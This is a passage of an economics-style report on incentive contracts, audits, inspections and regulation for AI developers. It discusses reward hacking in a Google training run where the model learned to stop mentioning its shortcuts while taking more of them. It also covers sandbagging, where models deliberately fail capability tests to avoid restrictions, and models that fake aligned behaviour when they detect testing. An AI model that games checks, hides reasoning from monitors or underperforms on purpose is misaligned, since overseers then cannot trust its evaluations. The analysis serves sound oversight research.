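The economist Bengt Holmström gave the standard answer in 1979, which economists call the informativeness principle. Suppose the principal already observes an outcome $y$, such as a year's incident record, and could also observe a signal $z$, such as the result of an audit. The signal is useless if the likelihood ratio is the same with it as without it:

$$\frac{\Pr(y,z\mid e_L)}{\Pr(y,z\mid e_H)}=\frac{\Pr(y\mid e_L)}{\Pr(y\mid e_H)}\quad\text{for every } y \text{ and } z.$$

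In that case, tying pay to $z$ would only make the developer's pay depend more on luck. If the two ratios ever differ, the best contract ties pay to $z$ at least a little, however noisy $z$ is.

The gain can be very large when incidents are rare. The table uses the earlier example of a developer that has square-root utility and a one-year contract, and whose safety effort lowers its utility by 1 unit. The audits' error rates are invented, and the last column excludes the auditor's fee.

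| What the principal observes | Chance of a bad result after careful work | After careless work | Extra cost of hidden effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents only | 0.1% | 0.3% | 250 |
| A weak audit only | 10% | 20% | 9 |
| A good audit only | 5% | 50% | 0.23 |

The weak audit fails one in ten careful developers and passes four in five careless ones, but it is still much better than a year of incident reports. A principal that already has the good audit would save only another half a percent of the extra cost by also looking at incidents.

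Some information is useful only when combined with other information. Suppose criminals attack AI models heavily in half of all years. In those years a careful developer has an incident 19 percent of the time and a careless one 59 percent. In quiet years the rate is 1 percent for both. The level of attacks does not depend on the developer's effort, so by itself it is no evidence of effort. But a principal that knows the level will not cut pay after an incident in a quiet year, and the principal's extra cost falls from 2.25 to 1.92.

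These calculations must use the probabilities that apply once money depends on the signal. If a careless developer can prepare for the good audit and cut its chance of failing from 50 percent to 10 percent, the extra cost rises from 0.23 to 19.

### Inputs, tests and incidents

Outsiders can look at what a developer puts into safety, how its model does in tests, and what goes wrong in use.

| Signal | What it reveals | How a developer can game it | Is it verifiable? |
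|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as staff and compute | How much the developer spent, but not how well | Label other work as safety work | The totals are, but their purpose mostly isn't |
| Test results | How the model behaves under test conditions | Train for the test, test half-heartedly or publish only the best scores | Yes, if an outsider can repeat the test |
| Incidents | Harm in actual use | Stop looking for small incidents or blame customers | Large incidents usually are, but their causes often aren't |

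Inputs are the easiest to count, because chips, electricity and salaries leave records. In 2023 the AI researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify what the chips had done. The chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the run and check that they led to the saved weights. This would make it hard for the developer to lie about how much compute or what data it used to train a model.

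But no check of this kind can establish that a training run was safety work. If a principal paid for every hour of safety compute, careless developers would soon report as much as careful ones, and the likelihood ratio would be close to one. Compute totals are more useful for deciding which developers to regulate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

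Test results are closer to what the principal cares about, and by 2026 the leading developers were letting outsiders run some of the tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing of whether the model helps with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. The White House accord also covers companies' internal controls and monitoring, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*.

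Most outside evaluation tests the model rather than auditing whether the developer did the safety work it claims to have done. Kierans and colleagues complain that AI developers reveal little about their safety practices and internal governance, and that the outside evaluators they hire test finished products. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract also has a reason to soften its criticism.

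Outsiders may learn less from a long report than they hope. Google's report on Argon has 217 pages, but thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found many of its scores impossible to interpret. Google also switched between two older models in its comparisons, so that Argon always came out ahead. The report was still an improvement on Google's 2025 risk report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kahn and Nolan wrote in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published that report weeks after releasing the model, and that one governance expert called it "meager".

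Serious incidents are the hardest for a developer to hide, because the victims notice them. Small ones appear first in the developer's logs, and the developer can keep the count low by not looking for them. A sensible principal would therefore punish the developer more for incidents that outsiders discover than for those it reports itself.

### What happens to the work nobody measures?

Tests and inputs cover only part of what makes a model safe, and paying for that part can reduce the rest. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. Let $a$ be work on something the principal can measure, such as the score on a standard safety test, and $b$ work that it can't measure, such as a search for unknown kinds of failure. The developer's cost is

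$$\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)+kab.$$

The number $k$ is positive if more of one kind of work makes the other more expensive, for example because both need the same few researchers. The principal pays $w$ for each unit of $a$. The developer also gets a benefit $v$ from each unit of $b$ for its own reasons, such as pride in its work or fear of a disaster. It does each kind of work until another unit costs as much as it brings in:

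$$w=a+kb,\qquad v=b+ka.$$

Solving these two equations gives

$$a=\frac{w-kv}{1-k^2},\qquad b=\frac{v-kw}{1-k^2}.$$

A higher reward for measured work therefore reduces unmeasured work whenever $k$ is positive. The table uses $k=0.5$ and $v=1$. Its last column shows the value of both kinds of work to society minus the developer's cost, assuming society values measured work at 2 per unit and unmeasured work at 3.

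| Reward $w$ | Measured work $a$ | Unmeasured work $b$ | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the principal pays the full value of measured work, which is 2, the developer stops doing the other kind. Society would be better off with a reward of 0.5, at which the developer does no measured work at all. If $p$ and $s$ are the values of measured and unmeasured work to society, the best reward is

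$$w^*=p-k(s-v).$$

The principal should pay less for measured work than it is worth, and the more the developer undervalues unmeasured work, the larger this discount should be. The principal can safely offer a strong reward for test scores to a developer that already cares a great deal about unknown failures, but should offer a weaker one to a developer that cares only about money.

The result reverses if the two kinds of work help each other. A tool that shows what happens inside a model could raise the model's test scores and also expose flaws that nobody had thought to test for. With $k=-0.5$, the same rise in the reward from 0.5 to 2 increases unmeasured work from 1.67 to 2.67. A principal should therefore prefer to reward measures that developers can improve only by doing work that is also useful elsewhere.

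*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a related result in which the agent is an AI system and the principal is its designer. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system never puts more effort into an unevaluated aspect than the designer would want, and it usually puts in less.

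They expect this to get worse as AI systems use more tools, because each tool can go wrong by itself and each pair of tools can go wrong together. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 things to check and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator that can run five checks per tool covers 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. This count probably exaggerates the difficulty, since one test of a whole task can reveal bad interactions among many tools. But if a regulator wrote a separate requirement for each known failure, the number of requirements would grow in the same way.

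Penalising a measure can make it misleading, as a training accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or scoring well without properly doing the task, also penalised the model's written reasoning by mistake. The model then used words connected with shortcuts 61 percent less often. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common, according to the passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

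If the signs in the solutions are reliable, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who watched only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. In a comparable run that hid the model's reasoning from the grader, the model kept writing about shortcuts roughly as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

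Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to regulators. If they fined developers for every shortcut a model mentioned, their cheapest way to avoid fines would be to train the models to stop mentioning shortcuts.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Many safety rules depend on how capable a model is. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that require stronger safeguards before release if a model does well on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer that wants to release its model quickly therefore has an incentive to get a low score, and the model might have the same incentive.

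*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies this problem with the AI system as the agent. It starts from the premise that a system can hide a capability but cannot fake one. For example, a system that can break into a computer can deliberately fail a test of that skill. A high score therefore proves capability, but a low score may come from an incapable system or from a capable one that held back, which is called sandbagging. The paper cites experiments in which AI models did worse on purpose after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

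Bergemann and colleagues then ask what permissions a designer should give after each score. In their example, the designer wants an action that matches the state of the world, a number between 0 and 1. The system prefers an action that exceeds the state by a bias $b$. The designer cannot check the state but can forbid actions above a cap. Lowering the cap blocks more excessive actions but also more correct ones. If the designer knew the bias, it would set the cap at $1-b$.

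In this example, a weaker system can take actions up to 0.7 and a stronger one up to 1. The last two columns show the caps the designer would choose if it knew which system it had.

| Which system is more biased? | Bias of the weaker | Bias of the stronger | Cap for the weaker | Cap for the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The weaker | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

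When the stronger system is more biased, it has a reason to sandbag, because pretending to be weak would raise its cap from 0.6 to 0.7. When the weaker system is more biased, it would benefit from a cap of 0.9 but cannot reach the score required to get it. The stronger system gains nothing by sandbagging in this case, so the designer does as well as it would with full information.

In general, a higher score must never lead to a tighter cap. If bias rises with capability throughout, the designer's best option is to set one cap for every system, and the evaluation adds nothing. Current safety policies mostly tighten safeguards as capability rises. This can still be right, because more capable models can do more damage, but these policies cannot rely on models or developers to reveal capability willingly.

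If a regulator's contract with a developer requires costly safeguards once a model scores above a threshold on a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer has a reason to test badly, for example by giving the model too few attempts or leaving out tools that a criminal would use. The regulator should let someone who gains from finding the capability run these tests, with enough access to train the model further if it seems to be performing below its ability. It can trust developers somewhat more with tests that reward a high score. For example, a developer can't easily fake a high score when its monitoring system has to catch attacks that an outside team planned in secret.

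Test results can still mislead in two ways. A model that has seen the questions in training can pass without having the underlying skill, so the questions have to stay secret. A model can also pretend to share its designer's values. For alignment, unlike capability, Bergemann and colleagues assume that any system can imitate any other, so good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that a system is aligned. It is even weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. According to thezvi, Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, though the effect on its results is unclear.

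### Random or scheduled inspections?

Safety work also changes between inspections, so a regulator has to decide when to come back. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study this choice for a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality stays the same until it is redrawn, which happens at random times, on average $\lambda$ times a year. The new draw is more likely to be high if the firm is making an effort at that moment. Customers cannot see quality, so they pay based on what they believe it is. The firm earns 1 a year if they are sure that quality is high and nothing if they are sure that it is low. An inspection reveals quality to everyone, and the regulator imposes no fines.

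A good result instead of a bad one is worth $1/(r+\lambda)$ to the firm, where $r$ is its discount rate. Effort today improves the result only if quality does not change again before the next inspection, which is $T$ years away. If full-time effort costs $c$ a year, the firm works when

$$\frac{\lambda}{r+\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-(r+\lambda)T}\right]\ge c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-(r+\lambda)T}\right]\ge q=\frac{c(r+\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

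If inspections follow a schedule, the firm is most tempted to shirk just after one, when the next is furthest away. The longest gap that still keeps it working is

$$\frac{1}{r+\lambda}\ln\frac1q.$$

If inspections come at random, at a constant rate of $m$ a year, the next one is always equally close. The lowest rate that keeps the firm working is

$$m^*=(r+\lambda)\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With a discount rate of 10 percent and $c=0.5$, this gives the following gaps:

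| Average time between changes in quality | Longest gap on a schedule | Average gap if inspections are random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 months | 2.8 months |
| 1 year | 6.5 months | 8.9 months |
| 4 years | 12.2 months | 14.7 months |

Random inspections need fewer visits than scheduled ones in every row. Scheduled visits must be frequent enough to deter neglect the day after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away, so they are more frequent than necessary for the other days. The advantage of random inspections is largest when quality changes quickly, because a firm can then neglect its work for months and fix the problems shortly before a scheduled visit.

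Scheduled inspections are better than random ones when the regulator mainly wants information. Under random inspection, an inspector sometimes returns to a firm found safe a week earlier and learns very little. If inspections are cheap, or firms would do most of the safety work anyway, the regulator should wait until its knowledge is out of date and then inspect on a fixed date. Varas and colleagues give aircraft checks as an example.

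When incentives and information both matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm gets a quiet period with no inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms and puts the rest into a pool for random inspection. In the middle row of the table, the quiet period would last three months. The regulator would then inspect 39 percent of firms immediately and the others at random, at a rate of 1.34 a year.

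Varas and colleagues cite a field experiment on workplace safety in the United States, in which random inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent compared with uninspected firms. This is good evidence that inspections work, but the experiment did not compare random inspections with scheduled ones, so it provides no evidence that random ones work better.

The model also assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth. If half of random inspections produce no usable result, regardless of the firm's quality, the regulator needs twice as many. If the same hidden flaw escapes every inspection, more inspections do not help, and the regulator needs better tests. Fines strengthen incentives by themselves, so a regulator that can impose them has less need for random inspections, and scheduled ones become more attractive.

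Random inspections also require commitment, because once a firm is working properly, the regulator would rather save the cost of the visit. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study an inspector who inspects only if it is worthwhile at the time. Periodic inspections are best in their model, and the inspector suspends them while a firm admits that it is breaking the rules, since there is nothing left to discover. An AI developer could similarly report a failed safeguard and fix it before inspections resume, if the penalty for reporting it is smaller than the penalty for hiding it.

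Inspections can respond to incidents too. In *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts*, effort makes harmful events rarer, and the principal can pay to monitor the agent, which guarantees effort. The best contract adjusts both the agent's pay and the periods of monitoring according to when past events occurred. This suggests that after a run of incidents, a regulator could place inspectors in an AI developer until the company has rebuilt enough of a stake to be trusted without them. This response is milder than the contract of Biais and colleagues, which shrinks the business.

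### Checks during training and before release

Whether a check is a surprise should depend largely on how quickly the developer could fix problems beforehand. Staff can switch on a data filter, restrict access to a model's weights or restart a monitoring system within a day. If they know when the inspector is coming, a good result reveals little about the rest of the year. A surprise check of running systems might have revealed earlier that Anthropic's contractor platforms were running without the company's bioweapon filters. Such a check would have been useful even if nobody was hiding anything.

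A flaw that a model acquired over months of training is hard to remove in a week, so a scheduled test before release can still reward work done long before. Varas and colleagues compare this to teaching, where surprise quizzes suit material that students can cram and scheduled exams suit material that takes long study. The comparison fails if the developer can quickly train the model to pass without removing the flaw, so the contents of a release test should stay secret even if its date is public.

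Information is also especially valuable just before release. Afterwards, thousands of customers may depend on the model, and nobody can recall it if its weights are public. This is a reason for a fixed check before every release, even if the developer needs no extra incentive.

A release test comes late for other purposes. It cannot show which safety work the developer considered and dropped, and fixing a problem at that point may mean repeating expensive training. Kierans and colleagues also warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, without regulators seeing them. A regulator worried about this would have to inspect a model before its first internal use.

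If a developer keeps reliable records of a training run, inspectors can examine a random sample afterwards instead of watching the engineers throughout. Suppose an inspector reads 5 percent of the weekly records. A developer that skipped its checks for 20 weeks then has a 64 percent chance of being caught, if the records would reveal the omission. At those odds, a penalty of 156 million dollars is enough to deter it from skipping the checks to save 100 million.

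Kierans and colleagues describe a standard for aircraft software that requires developers to document their work throughout the software's life, so that American and European authorities can audit it. However, staff can fill in forms without thinking about the danger. The paper cites research on Japan's nuclear industry, where officials and companies followed formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster but overlooked knowledge that made them uncomfortable. An inspector should therefore repeat some of the recorded tests and talk to the people who ran them.

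Sampling records also makes it easier for a regulator to commit to random inspection. Varas and colleagues suggest that a regulator with many firms can commit to inspecting a certain share of them each year. That commitment would mean little with only a few leading AI developers, but each developer produces thousands of records. A regulator could publish the share of records it will read and let outsiders check that it did.

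### What the law makes developers show

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more access than California law does. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They must also keep technical documents on how they trained the model, how much compute they used and how the model performed in evaluations, and hand these over if the AI Office asks.

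These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. The Commission can request further information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes the duties in more detail. Developers that sign it promise to send the AI Office a safety report on each such model and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test it.

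California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had revenue over 500 million dollars in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

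The Californian law covers some of what happens before release. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may see things that no inspector would. But it requires no outside audit, gives the state no general right to inspect training, and limits fines to one million dollars per violation. The calculation at the start of this section shows that a fine of that size would not deter a developer from saving 100 million dollars, even if discovery were certain.

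Published frameworks could matter more in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because judges consider which precautions were reasonable, not only which were usual. In 1932, for example, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. A victim's lawyer could similarly use a rival's published safety framework to argue that a developer should have done more.

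Both laws let developers keep much of their safety work from the public. Neither requires a developer to publish how many people and chips it assigns to safety, which checks it left out to meet a deadline, or the full results of its tests. California lets developers black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, and the EU keeps the documents it receives confidential. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed account of how a model failed a bioweapons test could help somebody build a weapon. But insurers, investors and customers cannot base a contract on documents that only a regulator may read, so they have to negotiate access. An insurer can make access a condition of cover, but a small customer probably can't get it.

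## How should a regulator act while the danger is still uncertain?

The contracts so far assume that the principal knows how likely an incident is after careful work and after careless work, even though it cannot see how much safety work the developer does. Nobody knows these odds for an AI model more capable than any before it. The developer will usually learn about them first, because it sees how the model behaves during training. It may keep what it learns to itself, in which case the regulator faces hidden information as well as hidden effort.

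It also doesn't know what there is to learn. Training a larger model may reveal a danger early, late or never.

### The best guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator and a developer who are unsure whether a technology is beneficial or harmful and start with the same belief about it. The developer raises the level of development $l$, which could stand for the compute used in training, and can't lower it again. As it does so, it learns privately about the danger, and at each level it decides whether to continue or stop. Given the same information, the developer would always go at least as far as the regulator would, for example because others bear part of the harm.

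The regulator announces a schedule $\phi(l)$, the amount the developer must pay if it stops at level $l$. If the regulator knew how the developer learns, it could look for the schedule with the best average result. Since it doesn't, Koh and Sanguanmoo have it judge each schedule by the kind of learning that would turn out worst for society. The best guarantee is the highest of these worst results:

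$$\max_{\phi}\ \min_{\text{learning}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V(\mu_l,l)+\phi(l)\right].$$

When the developer stops, it believes the technology is beneficial with probability $\mu_l$, and $V$ is the value to society of stopping at that belief.

A simple schedule achieves this guarantee. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part and can then go up to a limit $L^*$ at no further charge, but not beyond it. The limit maximises the expected joint gain of society and the developer under their initial belief. The fee equals what the developer would expect to gain by going straight to the limit without learning anything.

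Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technology has a 90 percent chance of being beneficial. If it is beneficial, level $l$ is worth $l$ to the developer and another $l$ to society. If it is harmful, the developer loses $l^2/2$ and society loses $5l^2/2$. Without new information, the developer would go to level 9, while society would be best off at 1.8. The limit is 3 and the fee is 2.25. In the table, the fee counts as a gain to society, and any learning happens after the developer has paid the fee but before development starts.

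| What the developer learns | Level without a rule | Society's result | Level with the fee and limit | Society's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | −12.2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| A test finds half of all harmful technologies | 18, or 0 after bad news | −24.3 | 3, or 0 after bad news | 3.8 |
| A test finds all harmful technologies | As far as possible, or 0 | A large gain | 3, or 0 after bad news | 5.0 |

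Without a rule, the imperfect test makes society worse off. A clean result raises the developer's confidence from 90 to 95 percent and doubles the level of development. The harmful technologies that the test misses then do four times the damage.

With the fee and limit, learning can't hurt society. The developer pays nothing extra for continuing, so it stops early only if bad news persuades it to, and the more cautious regulator would then want to stop too. If no such news arrives, the developer stops at 3, as it would have without learning, so the worst case for society is that the developer learns nothing. No other schedule can guarantee more, because the developer might also learn nothing under that schedule, and society would then get at most the joint gain at $L^*$.

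A tax on each unit of development gives no such protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, for a wide range of preferences, the worst case under this tax is that the developer learns from a steady absence of bad news. Each step without a disaster makes the developer just confident enough to take another, long after the regulator would have stopped. In some of their examples, society's possible loss has no limit. AI may well produce this pattern, since a model that could cause a rare catastrophe will look safe for most of its life.

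The drawback of the guarantee, shown in the last row, is that even a developer that knows for certain that its technology is safe must stop at 3. The regulator cannot tell whether a developer's confidence is well founded, because it would get the same request either way. A regulator that learns about the danger for itself can do better by raising or lowering the limit, but it should respond only to its own beliefs.

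Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their schedule to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms try out new products without immediately facing all the usual rules. More than 50 jurisdictions had sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. Firms probably like the freedom a sandbox gives them, but in the model, the guarantee that protects society depends on firms being unable to leave the sandbox whenever they like.

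The result also holds if the developer has to pay for what it learns and the regulator doesn't know the price, so it covers one kind of hidden effort, investigation. But nothing the developer does can make a harmful technology beneficial. A fixed limit therefore keeps a careless developer from going too far but gives it no reason to be more careful.

### Limits that rise over time

Some dangers become visible only with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that learns both by scaling up and by waiting. In this setting, the policy with the best guarantee is a speed limit, which caps the level of development at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the project itself with only its own information, and adjusts the cap as it learns more. The regulator would never later want to replace this policy, so it doesn't need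 to be able to commit to it in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if there are finitely many levels of development, no other policy combines this property with a guarantee that covers both the developer's preferences and its learning.

In one version of the model, waiting also buys time for safety research. A harmful technology becomes beneficial at a rate $\lambda(l,t)$ that depends on its level $l$ and the date $t$, but not on anyone's effort. The rate is lower at higher levels because larger systems are harder to fix. A developer that spends an extra year on safety research therefore gets the same protection as one that spends it preparing its next product.

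How strict the limit should be is a separate question. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. They leave open where limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Taxes, tests and permission to release

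A developer may also disagree with the regulator even when it has no private information. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are sincerely more optimistic than the rest of society, and ask whether taxes on harm still work.

Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer 10 billion dollars. The regulator sees a 10 percent chance that the model does 200 billion dollars of damage, so it expects a loss of 20 billion and wants to stop the release. The developer puts the chance at 2 percent. If a tax makes it pay for any damage afterwards, it expects to pay 4 billion and releases the model, even if it could afford the full 200 billion. If the developer and the regulator had agreed on the chance of damage, the same tax would have led to the right decision.

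The regulator could instead charge 20 billion in advance, which would prevent this release. But developers also decide how many users to test a model on before full release, and with an advance charge they can still choose the wrong number. Testing on more users exposes more people to harm but makes it more likely that everyone learns whether the model is safe enough. An optimistic developer overestimates the profit from a later release, so it wants too large a test. If the chance of learning whether the model is safe enough is proportional to the square root of the number of users, a developer that expects twice the gain from a later release chooses four times as many users, up to the number at which learning is certain.

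A tax tailored to each developer's beliefs would correct this, but it would charge optimists more, so every developer would claim to be a pessimist. A single rate for all developers can be right only on average.

The May 2026 version of the paper proposes a rule with two stages. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, the regulator permits release immediately. Otherwise it allows a test on a limited number of users and then, depending on the result, permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator calculates the limit from its own beliefs. It doesn't need to find out what developers believe, because they all want to test on at least that many users and so choose the limit. The rule also works when developers have limited liability, because it doesn't rely on their ability to pay. It achieves the best outcome, while the combination of tests and liability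 in an earlier version of the paper only came close.

"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developers are right to be optimistic, the rule will delay or block models that would have done more good than harm, and a tax on actual damage would have worked better. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer such taxes when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small and courts can enforce payment.

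The test is useful only if the regulator can still withdraw the model. If release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator can only permit or forbid release at the outset.

The result of the test is also public in their model, and the chance of getting a result depends only on the number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues give the real example of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 to learn about its risks. In a restricted release, most of the evidence would first appear in the developer's logs, and the developer could avoid a bad result by not looking for problems. The regulator would therefore need access to the logs or its own investigators among the users.

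### When to spend compute on safety

Gan's two papers of November 2026 include the safety research that limits and tests leave out. A developer divides its growing compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge $S$, which protects every later model. The hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, is

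$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

Capability $F$ runs from 0, at automated software engineering, to 1, at AI that outperforms top experts. Going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having a model of capability $F$ in use, and $k(F)\dot F$ is the danger of moving on to stronger models at speed $\dot F$. Only knowledge reduces both dangers. Slower development increases the total danger from the first term, because people live with each dangerous model for longer. It leaves the total from the second unchanged, because that danger is lower each month but lasts longer.

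The main inputs, including the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control) at full speed, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. In the forecasters' worked example, strict safety reviews lower the chance to 40 percent, and a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan infers from these figures that a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, an effect nobody has measured. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers give much lower chances of catastrophe, with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

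In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months. With this allowance, the early-spending schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a similar schedule lowers it to 14 percent.

To see why early spending is better, let $s$ be the share of compute for safety research and $i$ the share for customers. If safety research is equally productive throughout, and no minimum or maximum share gets in the way, the best ratio changes according to

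$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{s}{i}=-\frac{2\lambda}{A}-G-g+2r.$$

$A$ is the total hazard still to come, so the first term appears because knowledge gained later has less danger left to reduce. $G$ is the growth rate of compute and $g$ is the growth rate of service quality. Both make a given share of compute more valuable to customers later, so taking it early hurts them less. Only the discount rate $r$ is a reason to wait. With compute doubling every six months, growth and discounting alone reduce the ratio by over 10 percent a month.

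Part of this result depends on assuming that safety research benefits from its share of compute, not the amount. In reality, 5 percent of compute would support eight times as many experiments after 18 months as at the start. If the part of safety research that uses compute grew with the square root of installed compute, the growth term would disappear and the case for early spending would weaken.

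The extra safety compute could also come from capability research, which would give knowledge more time to build up before each new model arrives but make customers wait longer for better models. Under Gan's main assumptions, customers should give up the compute if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the total once capability research is finished. Otherwise, the developer should slow capability research as well. The answer is sensitive to how a developer uses its compute now. If capability research takes more than 64 percent, slowing it is always the better choice. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although this includes free users and some safety work.

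### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

A regulator may want to promise that the danger will never exceed a certain level and that development will not fall so far behind that a rival takes the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when it can promise both. A risk ceiling is a cap on the monthly hazard. In Gan's scenario, the cap is about 5 percent for three companies combined, and the deadline allows each new level of capability to arrive at most 12 months late.

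Without any safety knowledge, having the final model in use would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. To meet the ceiling, the developer has to halve this danger 5.8 times. If it put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. It has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development takes at full speed and the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could keep the danger under the ceiling without a delay of more than 12 months.

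Even 0.57 may be too low, because a developer that uses all its compute for safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore tests a plan in which the developer does build it. The developer does only safety research for a year, while its compute quadruples. It can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Later hazard that a month of ordinary safety research removes | Can the regulator promise both? |
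|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | Less than 4.8% | No |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | 4.8% to 5.8% | Unknown |
| At least 0.69 | At least 5.8% | Yes, by learning first |

At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, including everything in the first two and a half years. A company with no customers for that long would struggle to pay for compute that quadruples every year, but Gan assumes that compute grows regardless. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below Gan's assumed value, a milder plan is enough. The developer then learns for only seven and a half months, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years.

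These results assume that all the knowledge gained from early models still helps protect later ones. If half of it goes out of date, learning first achieves both promised results only when research is more productive than Gan assumes.

Some rules set how a developer divides its compute instead of how dangerous its models may be. The AI Futures Project suggests compute floors, for example at least 25 percent for published safety research and 70 percent for customers. Such rules make the timing of development predictable but not the danger. If safety research turns out to achieve nothing, Gan's floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development only prolongs the use of dangerous models. A ceiling on danger leaves the timing unpredictable. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the delay needed to stay under the ceiling grows from 12 months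 to 25.

### Where hidden effort returns

In Gan's model, the planner sets the shares of compute directly. The developer follows the planner's rule, has no interests of its own, and actually uses compute labelled as safety research for that purpose. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each rule, which makes it easier to see where a real developer could shirk.

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | What the developer could still hide |
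|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute for customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Research disguised as customer use |
| Pause, with the freed compute for safety | That capability research has stopped and the safety compute does safety research | Capability research under another name |
| Minimum shares for safety and customers | What each use of compute is for, and the published safety research | How good the safety research is |
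| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | The same | The same |
| Only older models may help with research | Which model the researchers use | Occasional help from a newer model |
| Risk ceiling | The hazard itself, as outside assessors judge it | Flaws it knows about and tests it didn't run |

Every rule that requires safety research depends on the label that inspectors find hardest to check.

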